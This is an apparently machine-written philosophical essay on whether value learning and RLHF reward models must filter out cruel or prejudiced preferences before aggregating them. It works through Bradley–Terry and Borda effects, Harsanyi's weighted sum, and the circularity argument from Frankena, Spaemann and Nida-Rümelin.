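# Whether value learning must filter out immoral preferences before aggregating them

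## Learning values from many people's preferences

Value learning means building an AI system's objective from evidence about what people want, such as their choices or ratings, instead of writing it by hand. When the evidence comes from many people, developers have to combine it, and some of the preferences may be cruel, spiteful or prejudiced. Moral philosophers debated what to do with such preferences long before anyone trained a language model, mostly in arguments about utilitarianism. The same debate now bears on how developers collect and use human feedback.

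Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave the usual reason for learning values at all. A machine whose only goal was to cure cancer would have no reason to avoid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Forbidding bad methods one by one does not fix the goal, because the machine keeps searching among the methods nobody has forbidden. Soares compared learning values to image recognition. Nobody can write a rule for spotting a cat in a video, but people can label examples and train a recogniser on them, and perhaps they could do the same with outcomes.

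Another family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers preferences from behaviour. The learner assumes that a person acts more or less effectively to get what they want, and looks for the reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that best explains their actions. Different preferences can often explain the same behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Better inference would reduce this ambiguity but would not filter out immoral preferences, so if Ben wants to see his neighbour humiliated, a perfect learner will learn that preference too.

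### From a comparison to a reward model

The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers start with a pretrained model that they have already fine-tuned. They show an annotator (a person whose ratings or comparisons become training data) two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use a large set of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Then they train the language model further so that its responses score higher.

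Between the choices and the scores stands an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Training runs the formula backwards. The developers know which response won each comparison, and they adjust the reward model to make those results as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

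log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A comparison adds a lot to this sum if the reward model is confidently wrong about it, and almost nothing if the model is confidently right.

In the last step, the developers maximise average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If they set the penalty low, a slight lean in the labels can become a large one in the language model's output because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, even a small gap in reward can then move a large share of that output from one response to another.

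The formula gives each response a single score, not a separate score for each person, so it treats disagreement between annotators the same way as uncertainty within each annotator. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting score for A is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The difference would also be 0.85 if all 100 annotators were unsure and each would pick A 70% of the time.

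### Pooling labels is already aggregation

Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or score. Fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled labels is such a rule, even if nobody chose it as one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". The annotator's identity is a standard example, since developers combine the labels anonymously. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score each response independently, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other candidates.

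A made-up case shows how this affects a prejudiced preference. A user asks for a joke about a colleague, and 100 annotators compare three responses: a joke that demeans the colleague's ethnicity, a mild tease, and a refusal. Sixty annotators rank the ethnic joke first, the tease second and the refusal last. The other forty rank the tease first, the refusal second and the ethnic joke last. The ethnic joke wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other responses. The tease wins 40% of its comparisons with the ethnic joke and all of those with the refusal, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward. If the refusal is removed from the set, the ethnic joke gets the highest reward because it beats the tease 60 to 40, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

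The winner also depends on how developers collect and process the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels on each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Under that rule, the ethnic joke comes first whether or not the refusal is included. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that qualifies the Borda finding. If a single evaluator labels each comparison, the method respects majorities and puts first any response that beats every other head to head. In the example, that response is again the ethnic joke.

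The reward model has no neutral "human preference" to recover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about pooled comparisons in general, and explains that the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. Each of these affects how much weight different people's preferences receive. An annotator who supplies a thousand labels has more influence than one who supplies ten, and a group that the recruiters missed has none. Pooling also discards the annotators' identities. If the developers later decide that some annotator's preferences should not have counted, the finished reward model has no separate entry for that person to delete.

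### The weighted sum of utilities

Welfare theory has an explicit rule to set beside this accidental one. It comes from the economist John Harsanyi, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that technical writers on alignment often appeal to it:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that n people assign to an outcome x, and each w is a weight that stays the same for every outcome. Harsanyi proved that the social ranking must follow this weighted sum if each person's preferences and the social preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone shares the same beliefs about what is likely, and the social ranking places one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it. His separate argument for equal weights is that someone who did not know which person they would be should give each position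 the same probability.

Adding up people's utilities requires knowing how much each person cares, which comparisons do not measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Asked which answers they prefer, most users mark down information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model favours answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons of this kind, however many it gets.

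Ignoring the intensity of preferences is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous. For example, if someone passionately hates a minority, the weighted sum includes that hatred at full strength, whereas Borda reflects it only through the order in which the person ranks the candidates.

Reward models can also violate the seemingly indisputable condition that if everyone prefers one response to another, it should rank higher. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues on reward models that score a response by a weighted combination of fixed features. Such a model sometimes reverses a ranking that every annotator agrees on, because it has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights. So even if every annotator disapproves of a cruel response, it may not score low.

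Neither rule depends on what a preference is for. In Harsanyi's sum, a weight of zero removes all of a person's preferences. Removing only the spiteful ones requires changing that person's utility function U before adding it to the sum. The theorem doesn't specify how to do this, though Harsanyi held that preferences arising from ill will should be left out.

### Three things called preferences

Which utilities belong in such a sum depends on what "preference" means, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three senses. Welfare preferences concern only how outcomes affect a person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences concern what is best overall, and already include the person's social and moral views. Elicited preferences are whatever a training method collects, and may be of either kind or neither.

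One person's preferences, moral beliefs and answers to a rating task can all differ. An annotator may prefer a chatbot that tells jokes about an ethnic minority because she enjoys them, while also believing that no chatbot should tell them. And if she is instructed to choose the less harmful response, she may mark the joke as worse without considering what she enjoys or what she believes chatbots should do. Only her preference for the jokes contains anything that someone might want to filter out.

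In practice, most labels are what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Annotators say how well a response follows instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than what they want from life. They can therefore give bad labels without malice, for example by failing to notice that an image is sexually demeaning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system trained on the labels of many such annotators will almost certainly cause harm. Filtering out malicious preferences would not remove these labels.

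Asking people for their all-things-considered preferences does not solve the problem either. Some people sincerely believe that members of a certain group deserve less. When preferences are aggregated, their considered view counts as much as the view of someone who believes in equal treatment.

### What exactly is in dispute

Here, an immoral preference is one that, by some moral standard, should not count as a reason to satisfy it, and the definition leaves open which standard is right. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI at all. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether a system should learn from everyone's behaviour or whether its designers should leave out people who are manifestly unethical. In his view, every method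 of learning from people requires moral evaluation, because someone has to decide whom the system learns from.

The distinction between moral and nonmoral value explains why that decision looks awkward. We can identify nonmoral value, such as that of pleasure or health, without first judging what is morally right. Moral value belongs to things like a kind motive or a just act, and calling these good is already a moral judgement. The satisfaction of a preference looks like a nonmoral good, since we can find out whether Ben got his tuna without making a moral judgement.

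A teleological theory first defines the good independently of the right, then defines right action as what promotes that good. The standard example in *Teleological Ethics* (Hurka, 2005) is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts even a sadist's pleasure in torturing as good in itself. Designers follow the same pattern when they treat satisfied preferences as the good and have a system maximise them. If they then exclude the sadist's preferences because sadism is wrong, they face the old charge of circularity, since they seem to rely on a verdict that the theory was supposed to derive.

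That charge runs together three questions:

- Must anything be removed?
- Must it be removed before the preferences are combined?
- Does removing it presuppose a moral judgement that the combined preferences were going to supply?

People who agree that cruel preferences must not decide the outcome can still disagree about when to intervene. A pre-aggregation filter removes or discounts some preferences before the system combines the rest. An output constraint leaves every preference in and limits which results the system may choose afterwards, so the ethnic joke could win the vote but never reach the user. Others may think removal is unnecessary, because decent people will usually outvote cruel ones or because even a cruel person's satisfaction counts for something.

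A filter also does not have to refer to morality. For example, a rule could discard the labels of annotators who contradict themselves, though it may miss a cruel annotator who is consistent. Even if every adequate filter does rest on a moral judgement, designers may still be able to use one by taking that judgement from somewhere other than the preferences they are filtering.

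## The circularity argument

The charge of circularity comes from an older dispute over whether good results are all that makes an action right. It depends on which of its two main ideas, the good or the right, a moral theory introduces first.

### Where the argument comes from

The political philosopher John Rawls used that order in his definition of a teleological theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defines the good first and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. Fink quotes this definition in *Is the Right prior to the Good?* and keeps the order, but drops the requirement to maximise because a theory may require only results that are good enough.

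In his textbook *Ethics*, first published in 1963, Frankena explains why the good in teleological theories has to be nonmoral. For a teleologist, an action is right if it produces at least as great a balance of good over evil as any alternative. If that good were itself moral, the moral value of an action would depend on the moral value of whatever it promotes, which Frankena calls circular.

Suppose someone holds that an act is right if it spreads generosity, that generosity is good because it is a moral virtue, and that a trait is a moral virtue if it leads people to act rightly. They can't know whether a particular gift is right until they know whether generosity is a virtue, and they can't know that until they know whether generous acts, such as this gift, are right.

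Frankena's requirement allows teleologists to identify the good with pleasure, power, knowledge, self-realisation or the satisfaction of preferences, but it rules out "the satisfaction of preferences that are not immoral".

The German philosopher Spaemann also makes this point in *La perversa teoría del fin bueno* (2001), the Spanish translation of an essay he published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in 1999. He discusses whether the Catholic Church should issue the counselling certificates that German law required before a legal abortion, and argues against consequentialism, the view that only the value of an action's results makes it right.

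Spaemann considers a law that benefits the majority and deprives a minority of its rights. Someone might object that the majority's gain is not a real gain because it comes with moral corruption. Spaemann answers that this objection does not work against consequentialists, since they may count only extramoral values. If they also counted moral values, their argument would be circular, because their theory would amount to the claim that whatever promotes a moral good is morally good.

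An annotator's enjoyment of an ethnic joke plays the same role in the argument as the majority's gain. If satisfied preferences are the good, that enjoyment counts toward the good, whether or not anyone ought to enjoy such jokes.

Spaemann states the circularity argument in a single sentence of the newspaper essay. He had already written a twenty-page journal article on the wider subject, *Über die Unmöglichkeit einer universalteleologischen Ethik* ("On the Impossibility of a Universal Teleological Ethics", 1981). The article also appears in his collection *Grenzen*, according to *Aufsatzsammlungen*, a list of his collected essays. The library record lists the article only in print, and no readable text of it has turned up online, so this section relies on the newspaper sentence for his argument.

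The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* raises the same worry about preferences, and its examples include a person who prefers to torture children. Defenders of a preference theory can respond by counting only some preferences, such as informed desires that would survive therapy. According to the entry, it is doubtful that such restrictions can solve every problem without assuming which preferences are for good things. That assumption would make the theory more directly circular than in Frankena's case, because it involves only the good. If a thing is good because people prefer it, we cannot choose which preferences to count by asking whether their objects are good.

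### Which theories it applies to

Spaemann aims the charge at consequentialism as a whole, which is too broad. Nida-Rümelin also rejects consequentialism, but his *Kritik des Konsequentialismus* (1993) describes a version that maximises a moral value, justice, without circularity. He borrows the measure of justice from Rawls. One society is more just than another if its worst-off person is better off than the other's. If those two people are equally well off, the comparison moves to the next worst-off person in each society, and so on.

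For example, suppose three people have welfare levels of 9, 5 and 3 in one society, and 20, 6 and 2 in another. The second society has the higher total, 28 against 17, but the first is more just because its worst-off person has 3 rather than 2. We can judge this without knowing what anyone ought to do. We can then add that people ought to bring about the more just society, but the measure of justice does not depend on that claim.

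Nida-Rümelin distinguishes "consequentialist" from "teleological", which many writers treat as synonyms. A theory is consequentialist if it defines the right as what maximises the good, whatever kind of good that is. It is teleological only if, in addition, the good is nonmoral. So every teleological theory is consequentialist, but a theory that defines the right as what maximises justice is only consequentialist, because justice is a moral good.

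The theory is not circular because it treats justice as good in itself and so does not derive all moral value from what things promote. If justice were good only because it promoted some further moral good, and that good only because it promoted another, the explanation would either go on forever or return to its starting point.

Nida-Rümelin also discusses a mixed case that is close to a filtered aggregate, a theory that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. That person's welfare is a nonmoral good, but the theory is not teleological, because a criterion of justice is the reason for maximising that person's welfare instead of everyone's. Likewise, each satisfied preference in a filtered aggregate is a nonmoral good, but choosing which preferences to include is a moral judgement. Designers can hold such a view consistently as long as they don't also claim to have derived what is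 right from facts about what people want.

The instruction to maximise the good rules out very little if designers may use this escape to build any moral verdict they like into the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that some philosophers think any plausible moral theory can be recast as a form of consequentialism. Nida-Rümelin himself objects to consequentialism on other grounds. He argues, for instance, that people who must always maximise a single impartial value, whatever it is, cannot sustain commitments and projects of their own.

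Frankena's definition also leaves out an older kind of teleology. Cahill, in *Teleology, Utilitarianism, and Christian Ethics*, describes Aristotle as the teleologist par excellence because he held that people act morally to realise human excellence, or virtue. This end is itself moral, it cannot be measured as a quantity, and one person's share of it does not reduce anyone else's. A follower of Aristotle therefore has no sum from which to remove spiteful preferences. The circularity argument is directed at theories that add up something nonmoral, and a system that aggregates preferences and maximises the result does this.

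Moral judgements can enter a theory of the good unnoticed. Fink imagines someone who knows that telling the truth will cause three other people to lie. If lies are bad, it seems best to lie and prevent the other three. Fink suggests that a teleologist can avoid this conclusion by letting the good vary from person to person, so that my own lie counts as worse for me than other people's lies. His reason is that I might have a special responsibility for my own wrongdoing. But this uses an idea of wrongdoing to define the good, when the good was supposed to determine what is wrong.

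### The argument restated for value learning

Applied to value learning, the argument has five premises:

1. The aggregate of people's preferences settles what it is right for the system to do.
2. Some of those preferences are immoral.
3. If the aggregate includes them, it sometimes puts a wrong result first.
4. Excluding them requires a standard of right and wrong.
5. That standard cannot come from the aggregate, because nobody can work out the aggregate before knowing what to exclude.

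It follows that something other than the aggregate settles at least part of what is right, which contradicts the first premise.

Suppose the developers discard the preferences of the majority who ranked the ethnic joke first, on the grounds that it is wrong to demean people for their ethnicity. They cannot have learned this from the labels, because most of the labels favored the joke.

The first and third premises are in tension. If the aggregate determines what is right, the option it ranks highest is right by definition, and nobody can consistently call it wrong. A developer who fully accepts the first premise therefore has no moral reason to filter anything. The developer could instead say that only the filtered aggregate determines what is right, and that the unfiltered one sometimes departs from it. That would make sense of the third premise, but filtering would then be part of the definition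 of what is right, and the developer would have to explain where the filter comes from.

Each reply to the argument gives up a different part of it:

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Count every preference | 2 or 3: no preference is immoral in the relevant sense, or counting immoral ones does not produce wrong results |
| Filter by whom a preference is about | 4: the filter looks at the structure of a preference, not at whether it is wrong |
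| Correct people's errors first | 4: the filter looks for ignorance and inconsistency |
| Let the aggregate choose the filter | 5: the preferences can supply the standard themselves |
| Filter by an open moral standard | 1: the standard settles part of what is right |
| Constrain the results | 1: the constraint settles part of what is right, and no preference has to be excluded |
| Treat the aggregate as evidence or as a procedure | 1: the aggregate never defined what is right |

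Rawls rejected the first premise when he held that interests requiring injustice have no value. Those who favor counting every preference usually dispute the third premise, for instance by arguing that decent people will outvote cruel ones.

People who deny the fourth premise have to distinguish between applying a filter and choosing one. Applying a rule that drops annotators who contradict themselves only requires counting contradictions, but developers also need a reason to choose that rule. If they choose it because contradictory labels carry little information, they use no moral standard, but they also have no reason to expect the rule to remove cruel annotators. If they choose it because it happens to remove those annotators, they have used a moral standard, even though the rule itself contains no moral terms.

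### Circular definition, circular justification and incompleteness

Critics who call a filtered aggregate circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and they are not equally serious.

A definition is circular if nobody can apply it without already knowing what it defines. A theory would be circular in this way if it defined a right action as one that the admissible preferences favour, and an admissible preference as one that it is right to satisfy. Frankena and Spaemann both make this complaint.

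Even so, a definition can be useful even if the same term appears on both sides. The equation x = 1 + x/2 has x on both sides and exactly one solution, 2, while x = x is true for every number and x = x + 1 is true for none. So one question is whether a circular definition of what is right has exactly one solution.

Circular justification is a fault in the evidence, and can occur even if every term has a clear meaning. Suppose developers discard the annotators who most often disagree with their reward model, retrain the model on the remaining labels, and then cite its close agreement with the remaining annotators as proof that it is sound. If the first model had favoured cruel responses, the developers would have discarded the annotators who objected to cruelty and found the same close agreement. They need a check that does not depend on the model, such as the views of people chosen without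 using it.

Calling the method incomplete is a milder criticism than calling it circular. A company might ignore preferences that express contempt for an ethnic group, on moral grounds that it states and defends, and aggregate the rest. Neither its definition nor its justification would be circular. The company would only have to give up the claim that people's preferences alone decide the outcome.

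Many moral philosophers would not count this as a loss. Cahill quotes W. D. Ross, who thought that anyone who tries to work with only the right or only the good will eventually need the other. But if the theory is incomplete, someone has to say where the missing judgement comes from. Elizabeth Anscombe put this question to consequentialists in a 1958 article that Nida-Rümelin reprints in part. She argued that they must already have a standard before they can call something a borderline case, and that in practice they take it from their own society or circle. She thought a whole set of conventional standards was unlikely to be decent.

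The five premises establish only that a theory with a filter must be circular or incomplete. Designers face the charge of circularity if they insist that the filter's standard comes from the preferences it filters, but only the charge of incompleteness if they take the standard from elsewhere.

### Letting the aggregate choose its own filter

In principle, the aggregate could supply its own filter. For example, a rule could admit a preference if most admitted people accept it. In a simple case, each person has one preference at stake and can vote only if the rule admits that preference. The rule defines admission in terms of admission, just as the equation has x on both sides. A solution is a stable set of people, meaning that if only they voted, they would admit all of themselves and no one else.

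Suppose group A has 55 people and group B has 45, and each person judges only their own group's preferences admissible.

| Who votes | Votes for A's preferences | Votes for B's preferences | Whom the rule then admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | Only A |
| Only A | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 | Only A |
| Only B | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Only B |

"Only A" and "only B" are both stable. The rule is therefore consistent, but it gives no reason to choose one over the other. (Admitting nobody is stable too, since without voters no preference can win a majority.)

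Designers could require the first vote to include everyone. The rule would then admit only A, purely because A is larger. If six members of A had belonged to B instead, B would have won by 51 to 49. If five had, the vote would have been tied and the rule would have admitted nobody. The result would be the same whatever the two groups wanted, even if A wanted to keep B out of the public swimming pools, while B wanted everyone to have access and rejected A's preference as prejudiced. In a real project, the numbers would depend on whom the developers recruited.

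Changing the required majority does not help. If a preference needs two-thirds of the votes, an opening vote by everyone admits nobody, while "only A" and "only B" both remain stable. If it needs only 40%, the opening vote admits everyone, including the people who want to keep others out of the pools. The designers have to choose the threshold, and any vote they hold to choose it will need its own threshold.

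The rule works better if only one group rejects the other. Suppose ten people have a cruel preference but accept everyone's preferences, while the other ninety accept one another's and reject the cruel one. A first vote by everyone removes the ten, leaving the ninety as a stable set. If only the ten vote at first, they admit everyone, and the next vote removes the ten. The only solution other than admitting nobody is to admit the ninety, which is what most people would want.

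But the numbers would be the same if the ten wanted to marry across racial lines and the ninety found this offensive. The rule would then exclude ten people who had done nothing wrong, so a self-chosen filter can have a single solution and still be wrong. Frankena makes a similar objection to taking a society's prevailing rules as the standard of right and wrong. He points out that those rules may themselves be immoral, as were the rules that once permitted slavery and racial discrimination.

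A more promising version would ask people which preferences they believe should count, not what they prefer. If many people are like the annotator who enjoys ethnic jokes but believes that no chatbot should tell them, a vote on standards could exclude the jokes even though a vote on the jokes would favour them. The filter would then rest on people's moral beliefs, which are separate from the preferences it removes, so the theory would be incomplete but not circular. This version would still fail with groups A and B if each sincerely believed that the other's preferences should not count.

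### Aggregation as evidence or as a procedure

The argument applies only to people who accept its first premise, that the aggregate determines what is right. Many uses of aggregation do not depend on this premise.

One alternative is to treat what people say as evidence about what is right. In Soares's comparison with recognising cats, whether an animal is a cat doesn't depend on how people label it. If 60 out of 100 people label a fox as a cat, developers who know it is a fox can discard those 60 labels without circularity. Similarly, someone who takes this approach to values can discard annotators' judgements that other evidence shows to be mistaken.

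The other evidence might come from a zoologist in the case of cats, but in the case of morality it will usually include further moral judgements. This isn't circular if developers use judgements they are sure of to help with ones they are unsure of. For example, they may be certain that torturing people for fun is wrong. They may then place less trust in annotators who approve of it when deciding how bluntly a chatbot should discuss a terminal diagnosis. The inference may be weak, since people with sound views on torture can have poor judgement about bedside manner, but it doesn't assume its conclusion.

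Treating the aggregate as evidence of what is right also changes how cruel preferences count. A sadist's wish to see someone suffer is good evidence of what the sadist would enjoy, but no evidence that anyone ought to provide it. Developers who ignore the wish when deciding what is right therefore lose no evidence about that question.

Aggregation can also serve as a decision procedure. A town may vote on whether to build a library or a swimming pool because it has to choose and a vote is a fair way to do so. Residents who lose can accept the result and still think it mistaken. The town's constitution may also keep certain options off the ballot, such as a pool that admits only one ethnic group. Excluding those options is not circular, because the vote was never meant to define what is right. The constitution still needs a moral defence from some source other than the vote.

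Under both alternatives, designers have to rely on their own moral judgement to filter people's preferences, even though a common reason for consulting many people is that nobody should have to trust a few designers' judgement. They can do so consistently, since they may trust themselves to recognise that delight in torture is immoral but not to settle disputes about religion or taxation. But the more preferences they exclude, the more the result depends on the judgement that aggregation was supposed to replace, and the circularity argument doesn't establish how much they should exclude.

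Standard training also pushes the language model towards higher-scoring responses whether the designers treat the reward model's scores as fallible evidence of what is right or as the definition of it. If a cruel joke scores highest, the language model learns to tell it unless the designers have some separate way to act on their doubts about the scores.

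## Aggregating every preference without a filter

Developers who count every preference don't have to decide which ones are immoral, so the circularity argument does not apply to them. But they must accept the results of including immoral preferences. How bad those results are depends on how common cruel preferences are and on whether the aggregation rule also counts the harm to the people those preferences target.

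### Wanting others to suffer

A sadistic preference is a wish for someone to suffer, held for its own sake. A spiteful person wants someone else to be worse off and may accept a loss to bring it about. A lot of behaviour that looks sadistic has another explanation. A spectator at a bullfight may admire the matador's skill and feel nothing for the bull. A sergeant who humiliates recruits to keep them in line wants obedience. Psychologists' questionnaires on sadism include items that people may agree with for other reasons, such as finding it exciting to watch a fist-fight, so a high score is weak evidence that a person wants anyone to suffer.

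Other evidence is harder to explain away. In surveys, a substantial number of respondents have agreed that they would enjoy hurting someone, or that they have hurt people for enjoyment. Some people send flashing images to strangers with photosensitive epilepsy to trigger seizures. Fehr and Gächter found in 2000 that players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, so they can't be doing it to protect themselves from those partners later. A person can also want a wrongdoer to suffer, and think that suffering fair, without enjoying it.

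Surveys of this kind rely on what people admit about themselves, and the anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. Neither is enough to estimate what share of a company's annotators would favour a cruel answer because it is cruel.

As with Ben's can of anchovies, a single choice does not reveal which preference motivated it. The bullfight enthusiast and the sadist both buy tickets, but if the organisers offered an equally skilful show in which no bull was hurt, only the sadist would have no reason to go.

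### Thirty onlookers and a hostile quarter

Suppose a town considers publishing the name and photograph of a man who cannot pay his debts. The policy would reduce his welfare by 10 units and give 30 onlookers 0.5 units of amusement each. The onlookers would gain 15 units, so the sum would be +5, and the town would adopt the policy if it added everything up. Without the onlookers' amusement, the sum would be −10. The policy breaks even at 20 onlookers. With 300, the sum would be +140, though the man would still lose 10 units.

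The same numbers could apply to a new road that takes one man's garden and benefits 30 commuters by 0.5 units each. Many people would build the road but refuse to shame the debtor. Since both cases weigh many small gains against one large loss, these people must be objecting to where the onlookers' gains come from.

Reward models can give hostility influence in another way, because they learn from choices and not from amounts of welfare. Imagine annotators comparing two replies to a question about asylum seekers in the user's town. Answer A is confident, well written and contemptuous of asylum seekers, while answer B is civil and rather dull. A quarter of the annotators always choose A because they like the contempt. The other three-quarters choose A 40% of the time, mostly for the writing. A's share of all the choices is

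0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then higher than B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the developers had recruited only the other three-quarters, the difference would be ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41, and B would have the higher reward.

The hostile annotators have a disproportionate influence because they always choose A. Their rate of choosing A is 50 percentage points above an even split, while the ordinary annotators' rate is only 10 points below it, so it takes five ordinary annotators to cancel one hostile one. A therefore wins as soon as hostile annotators make up more than a sixth of the total. But the hostile quarter decides the outcome only when everyone else is fairly evenly divided. If the ordinary annotators chose A less than a third of the time, B would win anyway.

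How much this lead matters depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is A's lead in reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. When β is 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time with the hostile labels and 40% without them. When β is 0.1, the figures are about 88% and 2%.

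### The case for counting everything

One argument for including every preference starts from the claim that nothing matters until somebody cares about something. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, develops it through a series of imaginary universes. In the first, there is no life and nothing matters. The second contains only Chris, who believes that his only duty is to build domino towers, so building them is in some sense right. The third adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who holds her view twice as strongly as Chris holds his. Tomasik concludes that it is best to stop the towers. Applying the same reasoning to any number of people yields preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences in proportion to their strength.

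The argument ignores why Dorothy wants the towers stopped. She wins by two to one whether she thinks they are dangerous or just likes seeing Chris thwarted. That is an advantage for someone who distrusts every outside standard. But in the case with one inhabitant, satisfying Chris's preference frustrates nobody else. That case therefore doesn't show that a preference keeps its full weight when satisfying it means frustrating someone else, let alone when that frustration is all the person wants.

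Other defenders start from pleasure. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart defends the theory and Williams argues against it. Smart imagines a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and delights in the thought. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. His reason is that the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

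Smart admits that the deluded sadist is repugnant, but tries to explain the feeling away. If we had received an electric shock in childhood whenever we tasted cheese, he argues, we would now find cheese itself distasteful. Similarly, because sadists in our world invariably do harm, we have come to dislike sadism itself, when our real objection is to the harm. Smart therefore finds it not so absurd to hold that "there are no pleasures which are intrinsically bad".

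Smart's explanation shows how we could have come to feel repugnance at sadism even if sadistic pleasure were harmless in itself. It doesn't show that the repugnance is a mistake, because a similar explanation would then discredit our liking for kindness, which usually does good. Smart doesn't insist that the repugnance is mistaken. He assumes that ultimate moral principles express attitudes and cannot be proved, and he accepts disagreement about sadism because he thinks its effects give us sufficient reason to abhor every actual case.

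The deluded sadist also shows that "counting everything" could mean counting pleasures or counting satisfied preferences. He feels pleasure, but he wants other people to suffer, and there are no other people. His life goes well if pleasure is what counts, but if satisfied preferences count, his main preference is frustrated and real victims would make him better off. Tomasik takes preferences about the outside world literally in this way, and suggests that reading a friend's private diary violates her preference even if she never finds out. Giving a sadist convincing fictional victims would therefore provide the pleasure he seeks without satisfying his preference that others suffer.

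The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gives the most systematic defence. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of anything ultimately depends only on its effects on individuals' utilities:

W = f(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Utilitarianism adds that f is a simple sum. To argue for welfarism, Ng imagines a world with no conscious beings, now or ever, and a world whose beings can perceive things but can never feel happy or miserable. He thinks nothing would matter in either world. He infers that in our own world, too, things ultimately matter only because of their effect on happiness and unhappiness.

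The last step needs more support, because feelings might be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that matters. Smart describes such a theory when he compares John Stuart Mill's view of pleasure to the product x × y × z, in which x is pleasantness. If x is zero, so is the product, but the other factors still affect its size. Someone could therefore agree with Ng that a world without feelings is worthless and still give a sadist's pleasure zero or negative value.

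Welfarists can count a sadist's pleasure as good without approving of the sadist. Ng compares a man who tries to save someone's life but accidentally hastens their death with one who tries to kill for fun and happens to do some good. He suggests judging motives and consequences separately, so that we can condemn the would-be killer's motive and still count the benefits. Similarly, an onlooker's amusement at the debtor's shame could come from a bad motive and still be a good consequence.

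Ng also counts less than he first appears to. He distinguishes a person's welfare, meaning happiness, from what the person prefers, and writes the preferences of someone who cares about others as

u = w + a × (the sum of other people's welfare)

Here w is the person's own welfare and a lies between 0 and 1 in Ng's example. Ng puts only w into the social sum because the sum already includes everyone else's welfare, and adding a person's concern for others would count that welfare twice.

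The formula also covers spite if *a* is negative. Suppose Ben's neighbour loses 10 units of welfare through a public humiliation, Ben gains 2 units from enjoying it, and his *a* is −0.3. His preference for the humiliation then has a strength of 2 + 3 = 5, where the 3 is how much he would want it even if he could never enjoy it. Ng's rule would count the 2 and drop the 3. It would give no weight to the preference of an avenger who wants someone to suffer but takes no pleasure in it. A welfarist of Ng's kind therefore already excludes some spite without calling it immoral, and the remaining dispute is about whether to count the enjoyment.

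### Hostile majorities

Ng counts the enjoyment people get from harming others, even in the ugliest cases. He considers a sex maniac who wants everyone to be free to rape, and answers that this freedom should not be a basic liberty if it reduces the welfare of victims, and of people afraid of becoming victims, by more than it increases that of rapists. Smart likewise relies on the harm sadists do. Both arguments require victims to lose more than those who harm them gain in all, or nearly all, actual cases.

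Much can be said for this claim. Assault and humiliation usually damage the victim's life far more than they improve anyone else's. Fear also counts against the policy. If each of the 30 onlookers loses 0.2 units from worrying about being the next debtor on display, the sum falls from +5 to −1. Townspeople who pity the man would lower it further. Harmless amusements may also score higher than the policy. A concert that gave the same 30 people 0.5 units each would score +15, so the town would choose the concert if it could afford only one.

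Ng argues against compensating people who are extremely disappointed that there is no life on Mars, partly because payment would encourage unverifiable claims of extreme disappointment. A town that gave weight to hatred would similarly encourage people to exaggerate or cultivate it.

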